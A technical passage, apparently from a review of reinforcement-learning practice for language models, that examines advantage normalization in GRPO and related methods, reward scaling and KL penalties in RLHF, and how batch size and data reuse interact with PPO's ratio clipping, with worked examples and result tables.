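$$A_\text{success} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_\text{failure} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Consider a batch with two prompts and eight responses to each. One response to the hard prompt succeeds, as do four responses to the medium prompt. The advantages depend on where the mean and the standard deviation come from:

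| Method | Hard prompt, success | Hard prompt, failure | Medium prompt, success | Medium prompt, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, no division | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Group mean, group standard deviation (GRPO) | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | 2.06 | −0.29 | 1.18 | −1.18 |
| Batch mean, batch standard deviation | 1.48 | −0.67 | 1.48 | −0.67 |

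With centering alone, the success on the hard prompt has 1.75 times the advantage of a success on the medium one. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation preserves that ratio, but dividing by each group's standard deviation raises it to 2.65. In the last row, the prompt does not affect the advantage, because every response is compared with the same batch average.

These numbers use the population standard deviation. By default, PyTorch calculates the sample standard deviation, which is 7% larger for eight values and would give 2.47 instead of 2.65. For thousands of tokens, the two are practically the same.

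*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) objects that GRPO's division introduces a "question-level difficulty bias". Groups in which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it increases their weight. Normalization in control typically uses a whole batch and does not have this effect. In the example, the hard prompt's share of the total absolute advantage rises from 30% with centering alone to 40% with GRPO. The medium prompt still has more influence, but less than without the division.

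Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") is a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. It maintained reasoning performance while using fewer tokens. However, it also does not divide each response's loss by the response's length, so this result does not isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what the division does in very large groups. Centering alone raises the average success rate $p$ across prompts. Dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead, because

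$$\frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

By this measure, improving a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% or from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as improving it from 50% to 51%. Both objectives reach their maximum when the model solves every prompt, so the paper treats the extra weight as a property of GRPO's objective rather than an accident. Someone who cares most about rare successes on hard problems might want this weighting, but it gives equal emphasis to problems the model has nearly mastered.

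In practice, small groups limit the effect. Wei and colleagues point out that when rewards are 0 or 1 and a group has at most 16 responses, a group with mixed outcomes has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most about two.

Graded rewards set no such minimum on the standard deviation. If seven responses score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the last gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer. When Wei and colleagues trained GRPO on Pendulum, a control task, with 25 actions, the 95th percentile of the groups' standard deviations grew from 22 to 657 times the 5th percentile. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gave as much weight to starting positions where every attempt scored almost the same as to those where there was most to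 learn, and GRPO scored lower with the division than without it. In all their other control settings, the two versions scored within 0.003 of each other.

*CUA-Gym* (2026), a training system for agents that operate computers, turns off the division for this reason. Its rewards already share a fixed scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and its developers found that dividing would amplify noise in groups with nearly uniform scores.

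Dividing by the standard deviation also doesn't correct errors in the group average. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time, and training discards every group of eight responses that all have the same outcome. The average success rate in the remaining groups is about 15%, which makes the problem look easier than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the division rescales this bias but does not remove it.

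### The case for batch-wide normalization

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) argues for computing the standard deviation over the whole batch. In a small group, an unusually high reward also raises the group's standard deviation, which reduces that reward's advantage. Hu and colleagues prove that this biases the estimate when rewards are normally distributed. In a batch of 1,024 responses, one reward hardly changes the standard deviation, so all the advantages are divided by nearly the same constant.

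They also warn that advantages become extremely large when the rewards in a group are almost equal, but this overstates the problem, because no normalized value in a group of $K$ can exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight responses. The actual problem is that trivial differences in reward can produce advantages as large as those from substantial differences, as in the example with scores of 0.50 and 0.51.

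REINFORCE++ has two versions, shown in the last two rows of the table above. The basic version subtracts the batch mean, so it needs only one response per prompt. The other version, for harder reasoning and tool use, first subtracts the group mean and then normalizes over the batch. The table compares both with GRPO. Unless otherwise marked, figures are percentages and are for the basic version.

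| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, Arena-Hard score | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Trained on MATH, tested on MATH-500 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Trained on MATH, tested on AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| Trained on 30 AIME 2024 problems, tested on the same problems | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| Trained on 30 AIME 2024 problems, tested on AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool, average of five tests (group-mean version) | 22.6 | 24.1 |

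On chat, REINFORCE++ matched GRPO with one response per prompt instead of four. The test with 30 training problems suggests that GRPO overfits more. The gap on AIME 2025 was much wider with 16 attempts per problem, where REINFORCE++ scored 40.0% and GRPO scored 0.4%. But GRPO had fit the training problems more closely, so REINFORCE++ may have scored higher only because it had learned less of the training set.

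None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the standard deviation. The basic version also changes the baseline from the group mean to the batch mean. The group-mean version keeps GRPO's baseline but uses a different formula for the KL penalty. About 70% of its lead in the last row comes from one test, AIME 2025.

More direct comparisons found smaller effects. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared prompt-level normalization, batch-level normalization and centering alone, and adopted the batch-level version as "marginally better". For *Magistral*, Mistral AI compared minibatch normalization, group normalization and no normalization, and saw no significant difference. It chose to subtract the group mean and then normalize over each minibatch. It cited Andrychowicz and colleagues for this choice, although their study had found little benefit on robots.

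The choice between group and batch normalization may matter more under unusual conditions. Hu and colleagues cite *DLER*, a method for shortening responses by cutting them off at a length limit. Its accuracy declined during training with group normalization but remained stable with batch normalization.

Some methods generate many responses but train on only a few, so it also matters whether the mean and standard deviation come from all the responses or only the ones kept. Suppose 2 of 16 responses succeed, and the program keeps both successes and two failures. With statistics from all 16, each success has an advantage of 2.65 and each kept failure has −0.38, so the four advantages add up to about 4.5. With statistics from only the four kept responses, the advantages are 1 and −1 and add up to zero. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) compared the two methods while training a 3-billion-parameter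 model on GSM8K and found that computing the statistics after selection worked better.

### Noise near the optimum

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* argues against normalizing advantages, even over a whole batch. As a policy approaches its best possible performance, the returns from its actions get closer to the critic's predictions, so the advantages and the policy updates should shrink toward zero. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation prevents this.

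Suppose the raw advantages in a batch are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their mean is 0.02 and their standard deviation is about 0.008, so normalization turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Advantages of 1, 2 and 3 would give the same result. If the small differences are only errors in the critic's predictions, the policy trains on noise as strongly as it would on real differences. Normalization also reverses the sign of the first advantage, so PPO discourages an action that did slightly better than expected. The paper argues that such reversals hamper exploration.

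In a test on the small set of 1,460 problems, which the model could learn almost completely, training reward was about the same with and without normalization, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up better without it. The normalized advantages spread over a wider range as training went on, while the raw ones stayed small.

On 40,300 problems, normalization again increased the size of the advantages, but by less, and removing it improved results only modestly. The researchers think this is because training had not fully converged. They still recommend raw advantages as the default.

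Adam complicates this explanation because it also enlarges gradients that have been small for a while, so it would partly restore the size of the updates even with raw advantages. Removing normalization might therefore help mainly by preserving the signs of the advantages, or by keeping batches with little signal from counting as much as batches with a lot. The ablation can't distinguish these effects, because it removes the subtraction and the division together.

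This problem may be less common in control. A simulated runner has no maximum score, so some actions remain clearly better than others. With a reward of 0 or 1, there is nothing left to learn once every answer is right. CartPole does have a maximum score, and in de Oliveira and colleagues' tests, PPO reached it and then declined. Normalization might have contributed to that decline.

### Continued use in 2026

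Normalization remained common in 2026. The PPO recipe in the verl library, which BPCO started from in June, normalizes advantages over each batch. In November, Wei and colleagues also normalized over each batch in all their PPO experiments, and they divided by the group's standard deviation in all their language-model runs with GRPO. They did not test either language-model setup without normalization, so their results don't show that it helped.

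The stage of training could explain why normalization caused no obvious problems in those runs. The best mathematics policies solved only about 57% of held-out problems, and the best terminal agents scored about 70% on held-out tasks. Real differences between good and bad responses were still large, so normalization was less likely to magnify noise. By contrast, BPCO's small test continued until the policy had learned nearly everything it could from the training set.

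The quality of the critic may also matter. If a new critic predicts 0 for every state and rewards are 0 or 1, no response gets a negative advantage. Subtracting the batch mean gives failures a negative advantage. An accurate critic makes this correction unnecessary, and BPCO's other changes are designed to produce one. Wei and colleagues pretrained the critics in their language-model runs, so a new critic's errors would not explain their choice there, but they could be a reason for a library to normalize by default.

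Normalization is also convenient when the loss contains an entropy bonus or a separate KL penalty. Without it, changing the reward from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles the advantages, so the coefficients on those terms must also double to keep the same balance. Wei and colleagues used neither term in their language-model runs.

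## Reward scaling, reward clipping and the KL penalty

PPO normalizes advantages after the critic has made its predictions. Control programs also rescale the rewards before the critic or GAE uses them. In RLHF, rescaling the reward model's scores also changes their weight relative to the KL penalty. Halving every score doubles the penalty's relative weight.

### Scaling and clipping in control

For simulated robots, Baselines divides each reward by a running standard deviation. Engstrom and colleagues set out the procedure. At every step the program updates a discounted sum of the rewards so far,

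$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t,$$

and divides $r_t$ by the standard deviation of all the values of $R$ seen up to then. If that standard deviation is 50, a reward of 2 becomes 0.04. As with advantage normalization, the result does not depend on the scale of a task's rewards.

The program does not subtract the mean. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, subtracting the mean would turn each of those rewards into 0, and the robot would gain nothing by staying upright.

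Baselines then clips the scaled rewards to a range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. For Atari games it keeps only the sign of each reward, so every reward becomes 1, 0 or −1. This removes differences in scale between games, but it also removes the difference between large and small rewards within a game. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost worth 200 points counts the same as a pellet worth 10.

Engstrom and colleagues found that reward scaling was one of the three details needed for the highest scores on Humanoid and Walker2d. Baselines also normalizes advantages, so the benefit probably comes through the critic, which learns small targets more easily than targets in the hundreds.

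Engstrom and colleagues did not include reward clipping in their ablation. When they searched for the best settings for PPO without ratio clipping, they found reward limits of 30 on Walker2d, 10 on Humanoid and 2.5 on Hopper. The best limit may depend on the robot, but the search also varied several other settings.

### The reward model's scale

A reward model needs normalization for a different reason, namely that the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. Its training loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss.

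Ziegler and colleagues fixed both the zero point and the spread. Their code multiplies the raw score by a gain $g$ and adds a bias $b$:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores for responses from the pretrained model. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, so a raw score of 7 becomes 2. Unlike the running statistics in control, these numbers stay fixed while the policy trains against a given reward model. In some experiments the team collected new human comparisons during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Normalization kept the successive reward models on one scale.

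Stiennon and colleagues only shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) did the same with human demonstrations. It notes that centering makes runs easier to compare and probably helps optimization "(if at all)".

It is reasonable to doubt that centering matters, because every response gets exactly one score. Adding a constant to all scores raises an accurate critic's predictions by the same amount, so the constant cancels out of the advantages. But centering matters when a program mixes reward-model scores with fixed rewards. Ziegler and colleagues gave responses without a period in the right place a reward of −1, which was one standard deviation below the pretrained model's average. If the scores had averaged −3, a reward of −1 would have encouraged those responses instead of penalizing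 them.

A single gain and bias also cannot correct differences between prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) normalizes each reward model with statistics from ten responses to each of 500 prompts. One of these models ranks responses perfectly but gives rewards 1,000 times smaller on half of the training prompts. Normalizing over all prompts leaves that ratio unchanged, so a KL penalty of ordinary size can outweigh almost any difference in quality on the affected prompts.

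### A token's reward with its KL cost

In RLHF with PPO, each token has a reward of

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\text{ref}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_\text{ref}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The last token also receives the reward model's score.

Hugging Face illustrates this with an example in which GPT-2 continues "usually" with ", he would". The table uses the probabilities from that example, a score of 0.4, and a $\beta$ of 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's code for the style tasks.

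| Token | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the policy | Log ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | 3.6% | 2.6% | −0.33 | 0.050 |
| he | 0.68% | 0.65% | −0.04 | 0.006 |
| would | 2.1% | 3.9% | 0.64 | −0.095 + 0.4 = 0.305 |

The first two tokens receive a small bonus because the policy gives them lower probability than the reference policy does. The KL penalty can be negative for a single token, but its expected value over the policy's own samples is never negative. Here the rewards add up to 0.36, so the total KL penalty is 0.04.

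Hugging Face's written explanation leaves out the minus sign before the KL penalty, but the totals in its logged samples subtract the penalty. One response has a score of 2.09, a KL of 19.45 and a total reward of 1.50, which implies a coefficient of about 0.03. The response mostly repeats the sentence "We're dating now", so a penalty of that size did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

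The scale of the score matters because of what the two terms together favor. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the policy that maximizes the expected score minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\text{ref}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The optimal policy depends on $r$ and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 1 higher, then with a $\beta$ of 0.15 the optimal policy makes the better response about 790 times as likely as the other. Halving the scores or doubling $\beta$ reduces this to 28 times. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, but the same ratio still determines the direction in which the policy moves.

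### Whitening the score and the KL cost together

OpenAI's 2019 code also whitens the token rewards in each minibatch, after adding the KL costs. It subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and then adds the mean back:

$$r_t' = \mu + \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

The division changes the score and the KL cost by the same factor, so it does not affect the trade-off between them. But the last term adds a constant to every token. Here is a minibatch of two four-token responses:

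| Response | Token rewards | Total | Whitened token rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 2, KL cost of 0.1 per token | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 1.9 | 1.6 | −0.29, −0.29, −0.29, 2.61 | 1.74 |
| Score 1, no KL cost | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.0 | −0.15, −0.15, −0.15, 1.31 | 0.86 |

After whitening, the second response is penalized 0.15 per token even though it never departed from the reference policy. In the 2019 style tasks, every response had 24 tokens, so the constant was the same for all of them and favored none.

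When responses differ in length and the standard deviation is below 1, the constant penalizes longer responses if the average token reward is positive and favors them if it is negative. This may explain why reward whitening led to shorter summaries in Huang and colleagues' 2024 reproduction of the summarization work.

Normalizing the reward model's scores before adding the KL penalty changes the penalty's relative weight more directly. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, dividing them by 2 doubles that weight.

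### Two different KL penalties

Schulman and colleagues' 2017 paper already contained a KL penalty, as an alternative to ratio clipping:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\rho_t A_t - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\text{old}, \pi_\theta)\right].$$

After each policy update, Schulman and colleagues measured the KL divergence. They halved the penalty coefficient $\beta$ if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubled it if the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target. Because $\pi_\text{old}$ changes at every iteration, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how much it changes in total. For example, a token whose probability grows by 20% per iteration is more than six times as likely after ten iterations.

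The penalty in RLHF has a separate origin. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) traces it to KL-control, which Jaques and colleagues used in 2017 to keep a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained version. The reference policy stays fixed, so this penalty limits the model's total distance from it. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep summaries similar to those the reward model had seen in training, and partly as a source of entropy. It also helped define Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, where labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

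Ziegler and colleagues combined this fixed reference with an adaptive coefficient. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target distance and adjusted $\beta$ after every batch:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_t, \pi_\text{ref}) - \text{KL}_\text{target}}{\text{KL}_\text{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

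If the target KL is 6 and the measured KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2. This raises a $\beta$ of 0.15 to 0.153. The coefficient can change by at most 2% per batch, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches, whereas the 2017 rule could double it after one.

Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the two penalties. For example, Hugging Face's description of OpenAI's code says the controller measures the divergence between the current and previous policies. The controller code it reproduces only compares a number with a target, so it doesn't show which policies are compared. Ziegler and colleagues' formula shows that the divergence is from the model that training started with. PyTorch documents a version of the controller, citing OpenAI's training script as its source, and there too a higher coefficient pulls the model back toward the reference model. PPO for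 RLHF thus restrains the policy in two ways, using ratio clipping relative to the previous policy and the KL penalty relative to the reference policy.

In later work, OpenAI chose the KL coefficient by hand. The book-summarization team mostly used 0.02, chosen to keep the KL divergence in a range it considered reasonable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that human ratings of InstructGPT were poor with a coefficient of 0 or 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. Coefficients do not transfer directly between systems because each depends on the scale of its system's reward model.

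### The penalty as part of the loss

GRPO moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) argues that such loss terms may be designed using principles for estimating the KL divergence, without considering the gradients they produce.

The difference shows up in the gradient for a single token. Let $q$ be the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Charging $\log q$ as a reward, as PPO does, multiplies the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by $\log q$, which is correct for the KL divergence. GRPO's loss term is $1/q - 1 + \log q$, and differentiating it gives

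$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{q}\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

The two factors are nearly equal when $q$ is close to 1. For a token that has become ten times as likely as under the reference policy, the correct factor is 2.3 and GRPO's is 0.9. For a token that has become ten times less likely, the correct factor is −2.3 and GRPO's is −9. GRPO's penalty is therefore weak against large increases in probability and very strong when the policy samples a token that has become much less likely than under the reference policy.

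### Tests on a chat model

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) tested several of these practices on a Chinese chat model with 7 billion parameters. Plain PPO led to what the paper calls "pattern collapse". The reward model's score kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The responses became longer, the policy became more certain of each token, and its KL divergence from the reference policy grew.

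Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation had helped on robots, but it made no clear difference to the course of language-model training, possibly because a reward model's scores grow less during training than a robot's rewards do when it learns to run.

Normalizing and clipping the scores did steady training:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right).$$

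One of the stable settings clipped scores at $\delta = 0.3$. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 76% of them hit that limit, which makes the reward almost as coarse as the sign of an Atari reward. A policy then gains little by finding responses with extreme scores, which often exploit the reward model's mistakes. But the KL divergence and the other warning signs still drifted upward, so Zheng and colleagues expected longer training to cause collapse. Looser limits led to higher rewards, but Zheng and colleagues did not take this as evidence of better responses. They recommend combining a loose limit with other restraints.

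They also cite Engstrom and colleagues for the view that reward clipping is ineffective or harmful in control tasks, but that study's ablation covered value-loss clipping, not reward clipping.

The KL penalty had a more lasting effect. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a coefficient of 0.05 kept training stable for longer, and the responses improved while the policy stayed very close to the reference policy. A smaller coefficient produced higher rewards but let the policy move further from the reference, as expected from the formula for the optimal policy. Anthropic had earlier used a coefficient of 0.001 and seen no significant effect from the penalty.

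The PPO-max recipe normalizes and clips the reward scores using running statistics, then subtracts the KL penalty. It also pretrains the critic, clips the value loss, limits the size of gradients, keeps only a small buffer of past responses, and mixes in some ordinary language-model training. Training was stable for 10,000 steps. On harmful prompts, human judges preferred the English PPO-max model's responses in 62% of comparisons and the supervised model's in 5%. On requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%.

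These comparisons show that the whole pipeline helped, but they do not include plain PPO. The evidence for individual practices comes mostly from training curves for one model size.

### Rewards from a checker

Most of the reasons for reward scaling disappear when a program checks the answers. If a correct answer always earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the scale is the same for every prompt and throughout training, and there are no extreme scores to clip and no arbitrary zero point to correct. Scaling matters again when a recipe adds other rewards, such as a bonus for the right format or a penalty for length, because someone has to choose the weight of each.

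The case for a KL penalty is also weaker with verifiable rewards. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, while a checker can verify a correct answer however unusual the reasoning before it. A policy can still exploit a badly written test, but Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. Long reasoning may also require the policy to move far from the starting model, which the penalty discourages.

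Several recipes from 2025 dropped the KL penalty, including VC-PPO and Magistral. Mistral AI dropped it from Magistral because the policy moved far from the reference policy anyway and because it judged that keeping a copy of the reference model was not worth the computation. DeepSeek-R1 kept a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps.

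Removing the penalty does not necessarily make the policy drift without limit. Lambert describes a GRPO run on OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with no KL penalty. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Lambert also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original. They attribute this to training on the policy's own samples.

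### The KL penalty in 2026

Recent recipes for agents have continued in this direction. According to Lambert, GLM-5 dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference policy at all. TMax, a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert worked on, sets the coefficient to 0 because a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

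Training agents has made it more urgent to control a different kind of drift, between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the data. An episode can last 20 turns or more, and the policy may change before it ends. The generation software also computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. In TMax, instability increased beyond ten turns and did not occur below five. Newer methods therefore limit this drift, which is closer to the purpose of PPO's original penalty.

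The main training libraries still offer the KL penalty against a fixed reference policy. Lambert reports that open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, applies the penalty in the loss with a fixed coefficient of 0.05, although the OLMo 2 run in the same code set the coefficient to 0. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's TRL includes the penalty in the reward for RLOO. verl still offers both a fixed coefficient and the adaptive controller from 2019, while TRL has removed its adaptive version.

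These options do not show how many training runs use the KL penalty. The case for keeping it is clearest when the reward model is learned, because the policy can still raise its score by producing text that the reward model scores incorrectly.

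## Batch size, reuse of data and ratio clipping

How much ratio clipping matters depends on how many updates the optimizer makes before new data arrive. PPO made hundreds on simulated robots, while some language-model recipes make only one.

### Data reuse in robots and games

In the Baselines settings that ICLR Blog Track documents, PPO collects 2,048 steps from a simulated robot, splits them into 32 minibatches of 64 steps, and passes over them ten times, making 320 updates per batch. For Atari, it collects 128 steps from each of eight copies of the game and makes four passes over four minibatches, for 16 updates per batch.

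Reusing data lets the policy learn more from each step, but it also lets the policy overfit to chance results in a small sample. Suppose an action did well by luck, and each update that includes it raises its probability by 10%. Without clipping, ten passes would make the action 2.6 times as likely. With a clip range of 0.2, the action stops contributing to the gradient after the second pass, when its probability has risen by 21%.

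OpenAI Five relied on very large batches. At the project's peak, 1,536 GPUs each processed 120 sequences of 16 steps, so each update averaged over about 2.9 million steps. Berner and colleagues measured reuse as the rate at which the optimizer consumed steps divided by the rate at which games produced them, and they aimed for about 1.

They tested higher reuse in runs of about a week, at an eighth of the scale of the agent they later trained from scratch. Using each step two or three times could double the number of updates needed to reach a given skill, and using it eight times may have prevented the agent from becoming competent at all. At a reuse of 2, each update needs half as much new game play, so if the number of updates doubles, training uses about the same amount of game play and twice as much optimization.

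Training on old data did similar harm. The OpenAI Five team first waited for each game to finish before sending its data to be trained on. Games can last two hours, and by then the policy had changed by thousands of updates, so the gradients were often useless or destructive. Even a delay of about 256 updates slowed learning significantly, so the final system sent data after every 34 seconds of play. OpenAI Five also clipped ratios at 0.2, so clipping evidently does not make old data as useful as new data.

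The Baselines robot settings had to produce a good policy from about a million steps, whereas OpenAI could generate more Dota games by adding machines.

### The gradient noise scale

The Dota team also contributed measurements to a theory of how large a batch is worth collecting. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, start from the fact that a batch of $B$ samples gives a noisy gradient. Its mean is the true gradient $G$ and its covariance is $\Sigma/B$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance for one sample. With a step of size $\varepsilon$, the loss changes on average by about

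$$-\varepsilon |G|^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. The best step size gives an improvement of

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_\text{max}}{1 + B_\text{noise}/B}, \qquad B_\text{noise} = \frac{\text{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}.$$

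If the loss has the same curvature in every direction, $B_\text{noise}$ simplifies to $\text{tr}(\Sigma)/|G|^2$. Wei and colleagues later adapted this simplified form to compare PPO with GRPO.

If the noise scale is 1,000 samples, a batch of 100 achieves 9% of the largest possible improvement per update, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size multiplies the improvement per update by 5.5, but the second multiplies it by only 1.8. Over a whole run, a batch equal to the noise scale takes about twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data.

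Across eight tasks, including Atari and Dota, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude. The noise scale grew during training as the models improved. McCandlish and colleagues expected it to be larger in complex reinforcement learning tasks, where random environments and the difficulty of telling which actions led to a reward add noise. This fits the batch sizes that had worked in practice, which were several thousand steps for Atari and more than a million for Dota.

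In Berner and colleagues' test, increasing the batch from 123,000 to 983,000 steps cut the updates needed to reach one skill level by a factor of 2.5. Under the theory, this implies a noise scale of roughly 270,000 steps at this early stage. The estimate is crude because the team did not retune the learning rate for each batch size. They also saw signs that large batches helped more as skill increased, as expected if the noise scale rises.

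### From many updates per batch to one

Language-model training kept large batches but dropped most of the data reuse. The table's entry for *GLM-5* (2026), a report on Z.AI's predecessor to GLM-5.2, is based on reading its batch size of 32 as 32 prompts with 32 responses each.

| Recipe | Responses per batch | Passes | Policy updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 512 | 4 | 4 |
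| InstructGPT, 2022 | 512 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeekMath, 2024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| DAPO, 2025 | 8,192 | 1 | 16 |
| *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, 2026 | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| Hou and colleagues, 2026 | 128 | 1 | 1 |
| *GLM-5*, 2026 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |

One pass over the data can still involve many updates. InstructGPT split each batch into eight minibatches of 64 responses, so by the second minibatch the policy already differed from the one that had generated the responses. DAPO made 16 updates per batch without using any response twice.

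With a single update per batch, the policy being updated is the one that generated the data, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Since $\nabla_\theta \rho_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ when $\rho_t = 1$, the gradient of PPO's objective is then the plain policy gradient. *GLM-5* lists clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.28, but its reasoning stage trains entirely on data from the current policy, so neither limit has any effect.

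This holds only if the generation and training software compute identical probabilities. Rounding and small differences in implementation make the probabilities differ slightly even when the weights are identical. *GLM-5* corrects for this with a second ratio, the training program's probability divided by the generating program's, and drops any token for which this ratio is below 0.5 or above 2.

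When training does not wait for generation to finish, the policy may also change partway through a response, in which case no single old policy produced the whole response. Hou and colleagues therefore compare the current policy's probabilities with those recorded during generation, so that one ratio covers both kinds of difference. They keep tokens with ratios between 0.7 and 6 in mathematics, and between 0.2 and 4 in coding. Unlike PPO, this method drops a token outside its limits even if the update would move the ratio back toward 1.

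### Larger batches on fixed hardware

Training with a larger batch takes fewer updates, but each update needs more responses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, measured whether this saves time on a fixed number of processors. The time to reach a target score is the total number of responses needed divided by the number processed per hour, so a larger batch saves time only if it increases processing speed by a larger factor than it increases the total number of responses.

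The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems, using eight responses per prompt and one update per batch. It raised Adam's learning rate $\eta$ in proportion to the square root of the batch size $B$. Adam divides a gradient by its typical size, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$ when noise dominates, so the useful part of an update grows as $\eta\sqrt{B}$. Since $N$ responses allow $N/B$ updates, total progress is proportional to $\eta N/\sqrt{B}$, which does not depend on batch size if $\eta$ grows with $\sqrt{B}$.

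The table shows what each setting needed to reach about 77% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The response counts are approximate because the team tested the model only at intervals.

| Responses per update | Learning rate | Updates | Total responses | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Scaled | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | Reference, 0.000001 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | Scaled | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
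| 4,096 | Scaled | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | Scaled | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | Scaled | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | Scaled | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |
| 2,048 | Not scaled | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 |

Increasing the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 responses required no extra data and cut the time by 29%. The saving came from generation, because a processor has to load the model's weights from memory to produce a token but can use one load for many responses at once. When the batch doubled from 1,024 to 2,048, collecting the responses took only 1.5 times as long, while the policy update took twice as long.

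Beyond a batch size of 8,192 responses, the extra data needed outweighed the gain in speed. The reason is visible in the gradients, whose length fell almost in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$ up to that size, as expected when noise dominates. Doubling the batch from 16,384 to 32,768 reduced the length to only 82% of its previous value, whereas pure noise would give 71%. If the squared length is the sum of a fixed signal and noise that shrinks with $B$, this implies a noise scale of roughly 30,000 responses, which is within an order of magnitude of 8,192.

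In the last row of the table, the run that doubled the batch size without scaling the learning rate took 42% longer than the reference run, even though the processors handled more responses per hour. Comparing batch sizes at a single learning rate can therefore make large batches look worse than they are.

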